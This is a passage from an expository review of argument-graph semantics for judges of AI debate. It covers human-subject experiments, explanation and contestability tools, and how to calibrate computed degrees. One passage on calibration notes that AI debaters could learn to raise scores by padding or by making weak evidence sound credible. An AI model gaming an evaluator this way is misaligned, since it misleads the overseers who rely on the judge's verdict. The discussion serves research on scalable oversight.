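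The researchers tested anonymity in two ways. Within a task, arguments in equivalent positions should get equal ratings. Between tasks, two graphs of the same shape should get the same pattern of ratings even if the topics differ. The average shares of answers that complied with each principle were:

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within a task | 71.5% | 91.4% |
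| Anonymity between tasks | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Void precedence | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | 38.8% | 57.2% |

Compliance was higher with the graph on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. On one item for anonymity between tasks, compliance was 7.3% without the graph (3 of 41 students) and 64.9% with it (37 of 57). The paper's tables swap the sizes of the two groups, but the percentages correspond to the counts given here.

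Higher compliance does not always mean better judgement. In one pair of tasks, two historians contradict a man about a painter's wives, and two detectives contradict a suspect's son about a murder. The graphs have the same shape, but a reader could reasonably trust the detectives more than the historians. Anonymity leaves out this difference only because the version tested has no base scores.

The same is true of maximality, which students' ratings satisfied only if they rated every unattacked argument in the experiment "very strong". One such argument was that tennis officials should give more money to young players because sponsors have too much influence. Students could disagree with this even though nobody had attacked it, and a semantics with base scores would allow for that.

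*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) found no benefit from graphs in a much larger sample. The 1,048 participants, mostly from the UK, each rated one set of three arguments on a five-point scale. Some read that it won't rain today, that the clouds show it will, and that the clouds are cumulus, which don't produce rain. Others read a similar exchange about natural and laboratory-made water, a topic the researchers chose to trigger a preference for natural things. Some participants in each group also saw the arguments as a graph.

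In this study, an answer satisfied reinstatement if the last argument, C, scored at least as high as the first, A, and A scored higher than B, the one between them. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of each group gave such ratings, and neither the graph nor the topic made a significant difference. Compliance with void precedence ranged from 44.4% to 69.8%. It was lower when the topic was water, but the graph again had no significant effect.

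This does not contradict the finding that defended arguments recover, because nobody rated A before reading B and C. Participants who read about the rain without a graph gave A an average of 2.30, B 3.16 and C 4.14. A is a claim with no supporting reason, and C removes an objection to A without offering evidence for A. A gradual semantics with base scores could produce the same order if A's base score were low enough.

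The two studies also differ in how well they prepared people to read a graph. The Belgrade students had a tutorial and repeated practice, while participants in the later study had neither and spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole questionnaire. Petrović and colleagues suggest that people may need a tutorial before a graph helps them. That seems plausible, but neither study compared people with and without one. Even after the tutorial, only about 75% of the Belgrade students picked the right graph out of three in the control questions.

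### Different graphs in different heads

When people decide for themselves how statements are related, they often disagree with the researchers and with each other. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) showed 69 people one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines, with 40 responses to each. Each dialogue had five steps. At each step, participants rated their agreement with every statement on a seven-level scale, explained their ratings and said how the statements were related. They could say that one statement was a good or somewhat good reason for or against another, that the two were related in a way they couldn't specify, or that they were unrelated.

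In the first dialogue, one speaker says that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The other replies that staff are often exposed to the virus, so it would be good for them to get the shots. At the first step, 18 of the 40 participants called the reply a reason against the first statement, and another 18 called it a reason for it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion with the task, and most participants later saw the reply as an attack. But averaged over all five steps, 31.5% of the answers called it a support.

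At each step, at most half of the participants recognised all the intended attacks, and at the last step only 30% did. They usually noticed that two statements were related but disagreed about how. For example, by the end, one speaker has claimed that the vaccine causes flu and the other has denied it. Of the participants, 52.5% called the denial an attack, 22.5% called it a support, and the rest could not specify the relation or saw none.

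Participants also used levels of agreement that fell between the labels "accept", "reject" and "undecided", which those three labels cannot record. This gives some support to gradual semantics as a way of describing opinions, but it does not support any particular formula. Some participants relied on knowledge they did not always disclose, and correct new information did not necessarily change their minds.

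Polberg and Hunter recommend representing uncertainty about the graph itself by assigning a probability to each version people might have in mind. In an AI debate, a simpler remedy would be to show the arrows and let the judge dispute them. Otherwise a judge who thinks *b* supports *a* will see the program reject *a* and not know why.

### Values and unspoken objections

People may also accept an argument because it appeals to something they care about. In value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* tests this idea in four experiments with 64, 62, 56 and 74 students in Argentina.

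In the first two experiments, Martina, a diabetic who has lost her insulin, enters an acquaintance's empty house to take some. The four arguments are about whether she may do so and whether she must replace the insulin. Students said which arguments defeat which, linked each argument to the right to life, the right to property or both, and stated how important these rights are. They then picked the winning arguments. The third experiment has only two arguments, one that a defendant should be convicted on the evidence and one that a court can't use the evidence because the police obtained it illegally.

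The researchers compared how well three models predicted each student's choices:

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Attacks and values | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Values only | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The model based on values alone did clearly best only in the third experiment. In that experiment, 70% of the students recognised that the argument about illegality attacks the argument for conviction. No argument counters this attack, but 45% still chose the argument for conviction as the sole winner, and only 27% chose the argument about illegality. In the first experiment, the three models performed too similarly to rank, and in the second, the models with attacks did better. The paper's general conclusion that acceptance follows values regardless of perceived attacks is therefore too strong.

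The second experiment also changed how students stated their values. They rated the importance of each right separately from 1 to 10, whereas in the first experiment they compared the two directly. Separate ratings may have been a poorer measure of preference.

The fourth experiment used two versions of a criminal case with the same graph. The first argument calls for acquittal in one version and conviction in the other. A second piece of evidence points the other way, but the police obtained it illegally. The model with values alone predicted 77% of choices when students read the acquittal version first and 64% when they read it second. The model with both attacks and values predicted 37% and 33%. This second model accepts two of the three arguments in each version, and the researchers counted its prediction as correct if a student chose either of them. If they had required both, the model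 would have predicted no student's answer correctly.

When students in the second experiment were asked about missing arguments, 19 of the 62 added an argument or comment, and 11 of these opposed the argument that Martina need not replace the insulin. One student pointed out that the acquaintance's life would be in danger if her own supply ran out. An argument can therefore look unattacked in the graph while the reader has an objection in mind. A judge's tool could prompt for such objections and add them to the graph before it computes anything.

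### Whether habits should set the rule

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question whether such findings can support a rule for how people ought to evaluate arguments, since people also reason badly about probabilities and nobody concludes that probability theory is wrong. The only defence they found of the principle that fewer attackers are better, apart from appeals to experiments, was Amgoud and Ben-Naim's remark that it is "natural".

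The philosopher John Pollock argued that human reasoning follows internalised rules, which would make careful human judgement some evidence of what the right rules are. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues hold the weaker view that a theory of good reasoning should use concepts people find natural, so that they can follow it, but may still disagree with how they usually reason. On this view, people's tendency to grade arguments is a reason to develop gradual semantics, but choosing a formula requires a separate argument about what strength means.

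This seems right for AI debate, where a computed result is meant to improve on the judge's first impression. A tool that matched people's habits perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. The experiments are more useful for showing which results are likely to surprise a judge, such as grounded semantics leaving the two explanations undecided.

The judgments people endorse on reflection would be better evidence for a standard than their first judgments, but few studies have examined them. Group discussion may make people think harder without showing them the principle at stake. The Belgrade students complied with the principles more when they saw graphs, but perhaps only because similar shapes prompted similar ratings. A more direct test would be to show participants two of their own ratings that together violate a principle, explain the conflict, and ask whether they want to change either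 rating.

None of these researchers scored participants against known facts, so their results don't measure how often people reach true answers. Even the treasure hunt had no correct place to dig. Following a principle can also make a judgement less accurate. In the dispute about rain, void precedence requires the highest rating for the unattacked claim that cumulus clouds don't produce rain. Large cumulus clouds can bring showers, so a participant who knew this would have been right to rate the claim lower.

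## Showing the result to a judge: labels, numbers, explanations and corrections

The table compares five ways a program can display its evaluation of the code change. The single degree and the ranking come from the h-categorizer with base scores of 1.

| Display | What the judge sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | b accepted, a rejected, the rest undecided | that c stands or falls with e |
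| Preferred extensions side by side | {b, d}: not safe; {b, c, e}: safe | which trace is more credible |
| One degree | c: 0.472 | which objections remain, and that the two traces conflict |
| Ranking | b, then d and e tied, then a, then c | that a and c are almost level, while b is far ahead |
| Range of degrees | c: 0.12 to 0.38 | what moves c within the range |

The range comes from starting every base score at 0.5 and letting those of b, d and e vary between 0.3 and 0.7. The h-categorizer then gives c a degree between 0.25 and 0.34, and DF-QuAD gives it one between 0.12 and 0.38. A judge who saw this would not give much weight to the third decimal place of a single degree. But the judge could mistake the range for a statistical confidence interval, when it covers only the formulas and base scores that somebody chose to try.

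For this dispute, showing the two extensions side by side seems most useful, because it points the judge directly to the traces. This becomes impractical when a graph has many separate standoffs.

### Reasons for a label

A program can explain a label by pointing to another argument, such as b for a's rejection or d for c's undecided label. *AF-XRAY* (Xia and Bowers, 2025) describes a tool that draws these reasons. It colours accepted arguments blue, rejected ones orange and undecided ones yellow, and arranges the settled arguments in layers. Unattacked arguments form the bottom layer, the arguments they defeat come next, and so on upwards. The reasons for a settled argument's label therefore always lie below it. In the code change, b would be at the bottom with a above it, and c, d and e would be outside the layers. The tool also plays down attacks that don't affect the labels, such as a's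 attack on c.

A judge can then switch between the possible ways of settling the undecided arguments. For each one, the tool lists the critical attacks, which are the smallest sets of attacks the judge could ignore to get that outcome. The judge would have to ignore d's attack on e to reach {b, c, e}, or e's attack on d to reach {b, d}. Xia and Bowers apply the method to *Pierson v. Post*, an American case about who owned a hunted fox. The outcome there depends on an unresolved conflict between the argument that mere pursuit is not enough and the argument that bodily seizure is not necessary.

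The judge can see from the critical attacks exactly what is still unresolved, but needs a reason from outside the graph to ignore one of them. It is also unclear how much such drawings help. *Visualizing Extensions of Argumentation Frameworks as Layered Graphs* (2024) proposes a similar layout but leaves user studies to future work.

### Reasons for a degree

A degree has no single argument behind it, so a program has to divide the credit and blame. The simplest method is to delete an argument and recompute. With base scores of 1, the h-categorizer gives the following attribution for d, the trace that shows passwords:

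1. With all five arguments, c has a degree of 0.472.
2. Without d, only a attacks c, with a degree of 0.5, so c gets 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667.
3. The attribution of d is the difference, 0.472 − 0.667 = −0.195.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, set out two alternatives. The gradient measures how fast the degree of c responds to a tiny change in another argument's base score. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of adding an argument to every possible selection of the others. For c, the three methods give:

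| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: "it fails the load test" | −0.146 | −0.111 | −0.301 |
| b: "the load test was misconfigured" | +0.090 | +0.056 | +0.056 |
| d: "a trace shows passwords reaching the log" | −0.195 | −0.161 | −0.325 |
| e: "a second trace shows none do" | +0.072 | +0.062 | +0.042 |

All three methods rank d as the most damaging argument. The gradient ranks reply e as more helpful to c than reply b, while the other two methods rank them the opposite way. The Shapley values add up to −0.528, which is exactly the change in c's score from its base of 1, whereas the removal figures add up to only −0.178.

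Delobelle and Villata explain in *Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation* why effects don't add up under the h-categorizer. Two unattacked arguments would each lower a target from 1 to 0.5 on their own, but together they lower it to 0.333, a loss of 0.667 instead of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Their own measure also differs, because it removes an argument's attackers before testing that argument, so that replies count separately. It gives d's effect on c as 0.4 − 0.667 = −0.267.

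A tool should therefore show which method it uses. Removal is probably the best choice for a judge because it shows what the degree would be if nobody had made the objection, which anyone can understand.

A judge might instead want to know what it would take to change the result. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* describes a way to search for changes to base scores that put the arguments in a desired order, while keeping the total change close to the smallest possible. In its example, a rejected credit applicant wants to know what would rank acceptance above rejection. The user can specify which base scores may change.

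Suppose the release depends on c having a degree above 0.5. The program can treat this as an ordering by adding an unconnected argument with a base score of 0.5 and requiring c to rank above it. The smallest change that works is to lower d's base score from 1 to just under 0.833, and the judge can then ask whether there is that much reason to doubt the first trace. The paper's search method is a heuristic and sometimes finds no change even when one exists. In other cases no change would work, for example if c's base score were fixed at 0.5, since attacks alone never raise a degree above the base score.

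Contrastive explanations show why one argument scores higher than another. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a program classifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. If someone asks why it is a zebra and not a horse, the useful answer is the stripes, since horses eat plants too. The program finds this by subtracting each argument's attribution for "horse" from its attribution for "zebra".

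In the code change, a judge might ask why the password objection (d, 0.618) is stronger than the load test objection (a, 0.5). By the removal method, b lowers a by 0.5, while e lowers d by only 0.382. The reply e has less effect because d attacks it in return, whereas nothing attacks b.

### Editing the graph

A judge who disagrees with a reason needs a way to challenge it. Researchers call a system contestable if a person can dispute an argument, an arrow or a score and see the result recomputed.

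ArgLLM-App, the web application by Dejl and colleagues, makes graphs contestable in this sense. The user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and a language model writes arguments for and against it, as in the earlier work on Argumentative LLMs. The screen shows each argument in a box with its base score, joined by green arrows for supports and red ones for attacks, and gives the degree of the claim as its "final confidence". Users can then make several kinds of change:

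- move a slider to correct an argument's base score
- add an attacker or a supporter to any argument
- type information into a chat, which the application can turn into new arguments
- upload PDF documents for the model to draw on when it writes the graph

Before starting, the user also chooses a semantics (DF-QuAD, Euler-based or quadratic energy), one or two layers of arguments, and up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument. At the highest settings, a graph could contain 73 arguments, so the two-layer limit does little by itself to prevent overload. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how argument maps should look, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes in each, or at most 20 nodes in total.

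The description of ArgLLM-App mentions no way to delete an argument or to turn an attack into a support. Setting an argument's base score to 0 is not quite the same as deleting it, because under DF-QuAD an argument with a base score of 0 and one supporter of degree 0.8 still gets a degree of 0.8.

Glassbox, the chat system by Nowak and colleagues, lets users remove arguments and shows the old and new values side by side. When the user submits the edits, the language model has to adopt them or justify keeping its original map. In the demonstration about the review request, the model accepted the user's edit, dropped an objection that the user's note had answered, and drew a new map that raised the claim's value further, from 52% to 63%.

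Labels can be contestable too. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests arguments and a separate program recomputes every label after each edit. A judge who concluded that the second trace was the reliable one could delete d's attack on e, and the release's label would change from undecided to accepted.

These edits correct one graph at a time. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) is about global contestability, where people can contest a model and not just one of its results. In AI debate, this could save judges from correcting the same mistake, such as an undercut recorded as a support, in every graph.

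### Weights on the arrows

Base scores alone cannot represent an attack that is true but weak, such as a misconfiguration too minor to explain the failed load test. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) address this in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* by giving each arrow a weight from 0 to 1. The program multiplies an attacker's or supporter's degree by this weight before combining it with the others. In the load test dispute alone, under DF-QuAD with base scores of 1, if the judge lowers the weight of b's attack from 1 to 0.2, the degree of a rises from 0 to 0.8 and that of c falls from 1 to 0.2.

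The method of Yin and colleagues can also run in reverse. The user chooses a degree for the claim, and the program looks for weights that produce it. It changes each weight slightly to measure the effect on the degree, adjusts all the weights to bring the degree closer to the target, and repeats until the degree is within 0.01 of the target. Yin and colleagues prove that, in graphs without cycles, weights can produce every degree between the lowest and highest attainable ones. In one set of tests, on generated graphs of up to 100 arguments, the program always reached its target, in less than 1.5 seconds on average. But the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so these tests provide little evidence about more extreme targets.

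In the paper's introductory example, a user wants to lower a film's degree from 0.827 to 0.3. Going by its figures, the user cannot do this by changing weights alone. Even if the user cancelled both supports for the film and gave the one attack its full weight, the degree would fall only to about 0.78, because the film's base score is high and the arguments about it are weak.

### Tuning the graph to an opinion

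No such limit applies in the load test dispute with base scores of 1, where weights can give c any degree from 0 to 1 under DF-QuAD. A judge who already believed that the release deserved 0.3 could ask for 0.3 and receive weights that produce it. The score would then be the judge's prior opinion but look like the outcome of the debate. Base scores offer even more freedom, since Libman and colleagues proved that, under the h-categorizer, any ranking can be obtained by choosing suitable base scores.

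Whether an edit is reasonable depends on the judge's reason for making it. A judge who lowers d because the first trace came from an outdated server has learned something about d. Lowering d because the release ought to be safe adds no information, but the resulting graph looks the same.

A few design choices could make tuning harder. A tool could hide the root claim's degree until the judge has finished editing, ask for a reason with each edit, and let the debaters respond to it. Glassbox prevents users from editing the claim itself. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed graph for the arguments a program extracted from documents and a separate working graph for all edits, so several people can start from the same point and compare their versions. The language model can propose changes, but they take effect only when a person accepts them.

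Vink and colleagues tried the system with four professionals, including one from law and one from immunology. The participants treated the role of evidence in an argument separately from its standing, which depended on things like its source and how recent it was. This fits with having separate controls for arrows and base scores, though four people are too few to establish it.

Researchers could measure tuning by recording judges' opinions before showing them the graph. If judges' edits moved the root claim towards those opinions even when the opinions were wrong, contestability would be making the tool less useful.

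### What users prefer and what helps them decide

People often prefer one display but decide better with another. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, asked 30 computer science students in Brazil to assess rankings of delivery companies. Each ranking came with either a table of scores or a few sentences of argument, for example that one company was better mainly because it was more reliable. The students rated their agreement with the ranking from 1 to 7, then saw each company's true probabilities of delays, damage and other outcomes and rated it again. A smaller change between the two ratings meant that the explanation had better prepared them to judge the ranking.

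Students clearly preferred the scores. They gave them 6.17 out of 7 for transparency, compared with 4.83 for the sentences, and 5.73 compared with 3.70 for trust. But the scores did not help them judge the companies better:

| Reputation formula | Average change with scores | Average change with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| TRAVOS | 1.97 | 1.80 |

Nunes and colleagues report no significant difference between these four results. The test statistic they print does not match its p-value, but their conclusion is probably right because the averages are so close. Most explanations also persuaded students to accept rankings that they later rejected. The sentences about TRAVOS did so less often. Based on those sentences, students rejected 35% of the rankings that they would eventually reject. One student who saw the point of the sentences asked, "How much is 0.002 of reliability?",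 and a judge could ask the same about the degree assigned to an argument.

Neither display in that study was an argument graph. The largest recent test of AI-written graphs is the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, with 204 people. Participants answered 15 puzzles, saw an AI model's reasoning for each and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five puzzles. Some participants read the reasoning as text, and others saw the same content as a map of supports and objections.

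On logic puzzles in words, people with maps followed the AI's wrong answer 14.4 percentage points less often and corrected it 12.7 points more often. The benefit came entirely from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 19.9 and 18.2 points. Yet people rated the maps less satisfying, less usable and more demanding than the text. On visual pattern puzzles, by contrast, maps reduced corrections by 23.3 points and led people to reject right answers 18.6 points more often, but people found them more satisfying, engaging and helpful.

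Debates are closer to the word puzzles, which is encouraging for argument graphs, but the gain on hard word puzzles was only 5.7 points and not statistically significant on a measure that also counts the cases where the AI was right. A careful reader can also check every step of a logic puzzle against the question, whereas the judge of the code change cannot tell from the graph whether the load test was misconfigured. The maps in this experiment showed arguments for one answer, not two, and had no computed labels or degrees.

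*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, gives some idea of what adding a computed result might do. People checked claims with help from an AI assistant, and the analysis covers claims on which the AI was not very confident. When the assistant showed only the evidence it had found, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims it had got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which is not a significant difference. Other displays led people to rely on the assistant too much, so their losses when it was wrong offset their gains when it was right.

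A label or degree on the root claim is more like a verdict than evidence. If the finding also holds for debates, a tool should show the judge the arguments and attacks first, and the root claim's result only after the judge has reached a provisional decision.

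## Calibrating what a judge reads into the output

A judge who sees "0.7" beside the claim that a code change is safe may take it to mean a 70% chance that the change is safe. The formulas do not justify that reading, because degrees need not follow the rules of probability. For example, passwords either reach the log or they don't, so the probabilities of the two must add up to 1. But with base scores of 1, the h-categorizer gives each of the two conflicting traces a degree of 0.618, for a total of 1.236.

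A degree also depends on how many arguments the debaters put forward. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2018), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, note that the highest degree in a dense graph may equal the lowest degree in a sparse one. A 0.7 from a long debate may therefore mean something different from a 0.7 from a short one.

The gaps between degrees are just as easy to misread. In their work on inferring attacks, Oren and Yun give an example with four arguments about whether some old tomatoes are rotten. The h-categorizer and the card-based rule rank the arguments in the same order, while the max-based rule swaps the last two. Oren and Yun remark that a reasoner would be less sure of the conclusions under the card-based rule because its degrees are closer together. But that rule generally divides base scores by larger numbers, which brings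 the degrees closer together even when the evidence is the same.

### What kind of strength a degree measures

The argumentation researcher Henry Prakken objects that "argument strength" covers several properties and that designers of gradual semantics seldom say which one they are computing. Prakken (2021), in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, separates these properties using Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. Logical strength has two parts, inferential and contextual:

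| Kind of strength | What it measures | For the objection that the code failed the load test |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | how well the premises support the conclusion, leaving other arguments aside | how good a reason a failed test is to think a release unsafe |
| Contextual | how well the conclusion holds up given all the arguments | whether the objection survives the reply about the misconfigured test |
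| Dialectical | how open the argument is to challenge in a discussion | how many parts of it the other debater could still attack |
| Rhetorical | how well it persuades an audience | how alarming the judge finds a failed test |

These properties can conflict. Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, compares two arguments that a student can't retake an exam. In the short one, the student can't retake it because they missed too many lectures. The longer one adds a step in between: missing too many lectures means the student made too little effort. An opponent can attack each step by denying its conclusion or by denying that the rule behind it applies, so the short argument can be attacked in two ways and the longer one in four. This makes the short argument dialectically stronger, but an audience that already believes too little effort rules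 out a retake may find the longer one more persuasive. Neither comparison settles whether the student may retake the exam.

The same ambiguity can affect experiments. Twenty people rated IBM's Debater system by saying how much they agreed that the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". Prakken notes that nobody knows which kind of strength they were judging. A judge in an AI debate could likewise reward the better performance even though the developer wanted to know which answer was true.

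The 2024 paper measures dialectical strength by the number of ways an opponent could successfully attack an argument by adding new arguments. Most of the proposed principles for ranking arguments, including void precedence, fail for this measure. Prakken accepts that this does not prove the principles wrong, but observes that most of them rest on intuition. He also warns that a model that counts attackers encourages people to obstruct a discussion with nonsensical objections, a problem similar to padding under the h-categorizer.

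His other complaint is about what the nodes stand for. Some researchers treat a node as a statement, and others as a complete piece of reasoning with premises and a conclusion. The difference matters when one argument supports another. In Prakken's example, John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary supports John by saying that Nixon regularly attended a Quaker church, and Bob replies that Nixon went only to please his wife. Bob has defeated Mary's argument, but he has weakened John's only if the audience didn't already accept that Nixon was a Quaker.

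Counting supporters can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose one argument has a single premise with one supporter, and another has two premises and two supporters that both support the same premise. The second argument has more supporters, but one of its premises has none.

There are partial replies to these criticisms. Amgoud, as the 2024 paper quotes her, says that an argument's strength depends on how plausible its premises are, how well they support the claim, and how acceptable the claim already was, and that attacks expose weaknesses in these components. This comes close to saying that degrees measure contextual strength, though a failed objection exposes no weakness. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* computes degrees for arguments with internal structure, as Prakken would like, though it is not a direct reply. It notes that such work has only recently begun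 to receive attention.

Prakken concedes that weighing supports against attacks makes sense when the nodes are statements. Many graphs for AI debate have nodes of this kind, including the one for the code change, where "it fails the load test" is a statement. His point that designers should say what their numbers measure still applies to these graphs.

### The argument and its claim

Even a genuine probability for an argument would not be the probability of its claim. Prakken's *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure* defines the probability of an argument as the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true together. Suppose an argument for release has two independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, and the release is 90% likely to be safe if both are true. The argument then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

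The release could also be safe for other reasons. If it is safe 80% of the time when at least one premise is false, its total probability of being safe is 0.729 + 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.881. A judge who read 0.729 as the chance of a safe release would be too pessimistic.

Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) also separate claims from arguments in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*. They hold that it is sometimes more natural to ask which claims a person accepts in a debate than which arguments, and that a person can rationally reject an argument out of doubt, without having a counterargument. A judge who doubts that the load test was misconfigured could therefore reject b, although nothing in the graph attacks it.

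### Numbers that state a belief

Hunter and colleagues avoid the problem of interpreting degrees by starting with beliefs. In their epistemic approach, a person distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of arguments. An argument's probability is the total belief assigned to the sets that contain it. The person believes the argument if its probability is above 0.5, disbelieves it if it is below 0.5, and does neither at exactly 0.5.

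For the code change, a judge might distribute belief as follows:

| Set of arguments | Belief |
|---|---|
| {b, c, e}: misconfigured test, safe release, no passwords in the log | 0.6 |
| {b, d}: misconfigured test, passwords in the log | 0.3 |
| {a, d}: genuine test failure, passwords in the log | 0.1 |

This judge thinks the release is 60% likely to be safe and the test 90% likely to have been misconfigured.

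Someone writes constraints that limit belief in one argument based on belief in another, and no formula derives these numbers from the arrows. For the two traces, the constraint could be p(d) + p(e) ≤ 1, which the table satisfies but two degrees of 0.618 would not. For the password objection, it could be that if p(d) is above 0.5, then p(c) is at most 0.5.

Different people can have different constraints for the same arguments. In one of the paper's examples, a travel app predicts that Jack and Jill's train will arrive on time. The prediction does not affect what Jack believes because he has found the app unreliable, while Jill trusts it because she has always found the app reliable. A gradual semantics would apply the same formula to both, although different base scores could capture some of the difference.

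The approach requires more from its users than a gradual semantics does. Five arguments have 32 possible sets, and the paper leaves open how to obtain the beliefs and constraints, beyond suggesting that crowdsourced data could help. Constraints may also allow a wide range of belief values. If the judge's belief in d is 0.6, the constraint on c allows anything from 0 to 0.5. Hunter and colleagues see this flexibility as useful, but a judge who wants help with a decision may not find it so.

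Another way to get a probability is to average over several evaluations. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) adapts Lotfi Zadeh's idea of the probability of a fuzzy event, one that can hold to a degree. Zadeh averages the degrees across possible situations, weighted by each situation's probability.

For example, DF-QuAD has many solutions for the code change when base scores are 1. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to the solution in which c has a degree of 1, 0.2 to the one in which it has a degree of 0.5, and 0.3 to the one in which it has a degree of 0. The probability of c is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6. This result depends on weights the judge supplied, so a single degree still has no probability attached to it.

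A judge can state beliefs as probabilities that satisfy every constraint and still be wrong far more often than those probabilities imply. Detecting this requires comparing the probabilities with a record of outcomes.

### Calibrating degrees and labels

Calibration is the match between a stated confidence and how often the claims given that confidence are true. To check a formula's calibration, a developer needs debates about claims whose truth is already known. The Brier score then measures how far a set of stated probabilities is from the outcomes:

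Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a program evaluates 100 claims. It gives 50 of them a degree of 0.8, and 30 of these are true. It gives the other 50 a degree of 0.3, and 20 of these are true. Read as probabilities, the degrees score as follows:

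- For the claims at 0.8: (30 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 50 = 0.280
- For the claims at 0.3: (20 × 0.7² + 30 × 0.3²) / 50 = 0.250
- For all 100 claims: 0.265

This is worse than saying 50% every time. The developer can improve the score by replacing each degree with the share of claims that turned out to be true, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.3 becomes 0.4:

| How the judge reads the output | Higher group | Lower group | Brier score | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
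|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels as certainties | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 60% |
| Degrees as probabilities | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.265 | 60% |
| Remapped degrees | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.240 | 60% |

Accuracy stays at 60% because remapping leaves each group on the same side of 0.5. The improvement is still useful if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose each claim is that a change is safe to release, and that delaying a safe change counts as a loss of 1 unit and releasing an unsafe one as a loss of 3. The judge should then release a change only when the chance that it is safe is above 75%. A judge who took 0.8 at face value would release all 50 changes in the higher group, including 20 unsafe ones, for a loss of 60 units. A judge who saw 0.6 would delay all 50, including 30 safe ones, for a loss of 30.

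Remapping can also raise accuracy if it moves a group of claims across the threshold. For example, a root claim with a base score of 0.5 can never rise above 0.5 in a graph that contains only attacks. But if 70% of claims with a degree of 0.45 turned out to be true, remapping would move them above the threshold and correct most of their verdicts.

Labels also need calibrating. If the program marks a claim "accepted" when its score is above 0.5 and "rejected" otherwise, accepted claims are true 60% of the time and rejected claims 40% of the time, but a judge can't tell this from the labels alone. An extension-based semantics also needs a record of how often "undecided" claims turn out to be true, because the rate may be far from 50%.

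A calibration record is only a guide to similar debates. The 60% comes from 50 claims and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It also depends on the share of claims that were true. In the example, half were true, and the program accepted 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. If only 20% of the claims in a new set were true and the acceptance rates stayed the same, an accepted claim would be true 27% of the time. Experiments on debate usually pair one correct answer with one incorrect answer, but the questions a company puts to its AI systems may have a different balance of correct and incorrect answers.

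Training can also make the record out of date. If debaters learn to raise the degree by padding or by making weak evidence sound credible, a degree of 0.8 will be weaker evidence for a claim than it was when the developer measured it. The developer should test calibration again after each round of training, on claims that were not used to choose the new values.

### How a judge interprets the number

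A calibrated number can still mislead a judge who interprets it differently from the developer. Suppose a judge has learned from experience to discount the program's degrees by a quarter, and so reads 0.8 as 0.6, which is already well calibrated for the higher group in the example. If the developer then remaps the display to 0.6 without telling the judge, the judge will read it as 0.45, and the Brier score for that group will worsen from 0.240 to 0.2625. A similar double discount occurs when people confuse base scores with degrees.

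A developer could detect this by showing judges a degree and asking how likely they think the claim is to be true. Their answers would show how they interpret the number, whether or not it is right.

If words replaced the number, a judge would still have to decide whether "probably" means 55% or 85%. A statement such as "of 50 earlier claims with this result, 30 were true" leaves less to interpret and shows how much evidence the figure is based on, though the judge must still consider whether the earlier claims were like this one.

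A judge may also understand the number without knowing how much to rely on it. They could know that "accepted" means 60% and still let the label override a much better judgement of their own. Some displays in *Human-AI Complementarity* similarly led people to rely on the AI too much.

### Forecasting with argument graphs

Forecasting suits research on calibration because the answers eventually become known. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, use argument graphs to help a group predict events, and they keep the computed degrees separate from the forecast. Their example question is whether the organisers will cancel or postpone the Tokyo 2020 Olympics:

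1. The group starts from an agreed probability, such as 15%.
2. A participant proposes a new one, such as 75%, and may give evidence. Here the evidence is a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public want the Games cancelled.
3. Others argue that the proposal is too high or too low. One says that the organisers will ignore public opinion, and another that opposition parties will use the poll to press for cancellation.
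4. Participants add arguments for and against these points and vote on them with numbers from 0 to 1.
5. Each participant states a probability. The program blocks any forecast that it judges irrational in light of that participant's own arguments and votes, and combines the rest into the new group forecast.

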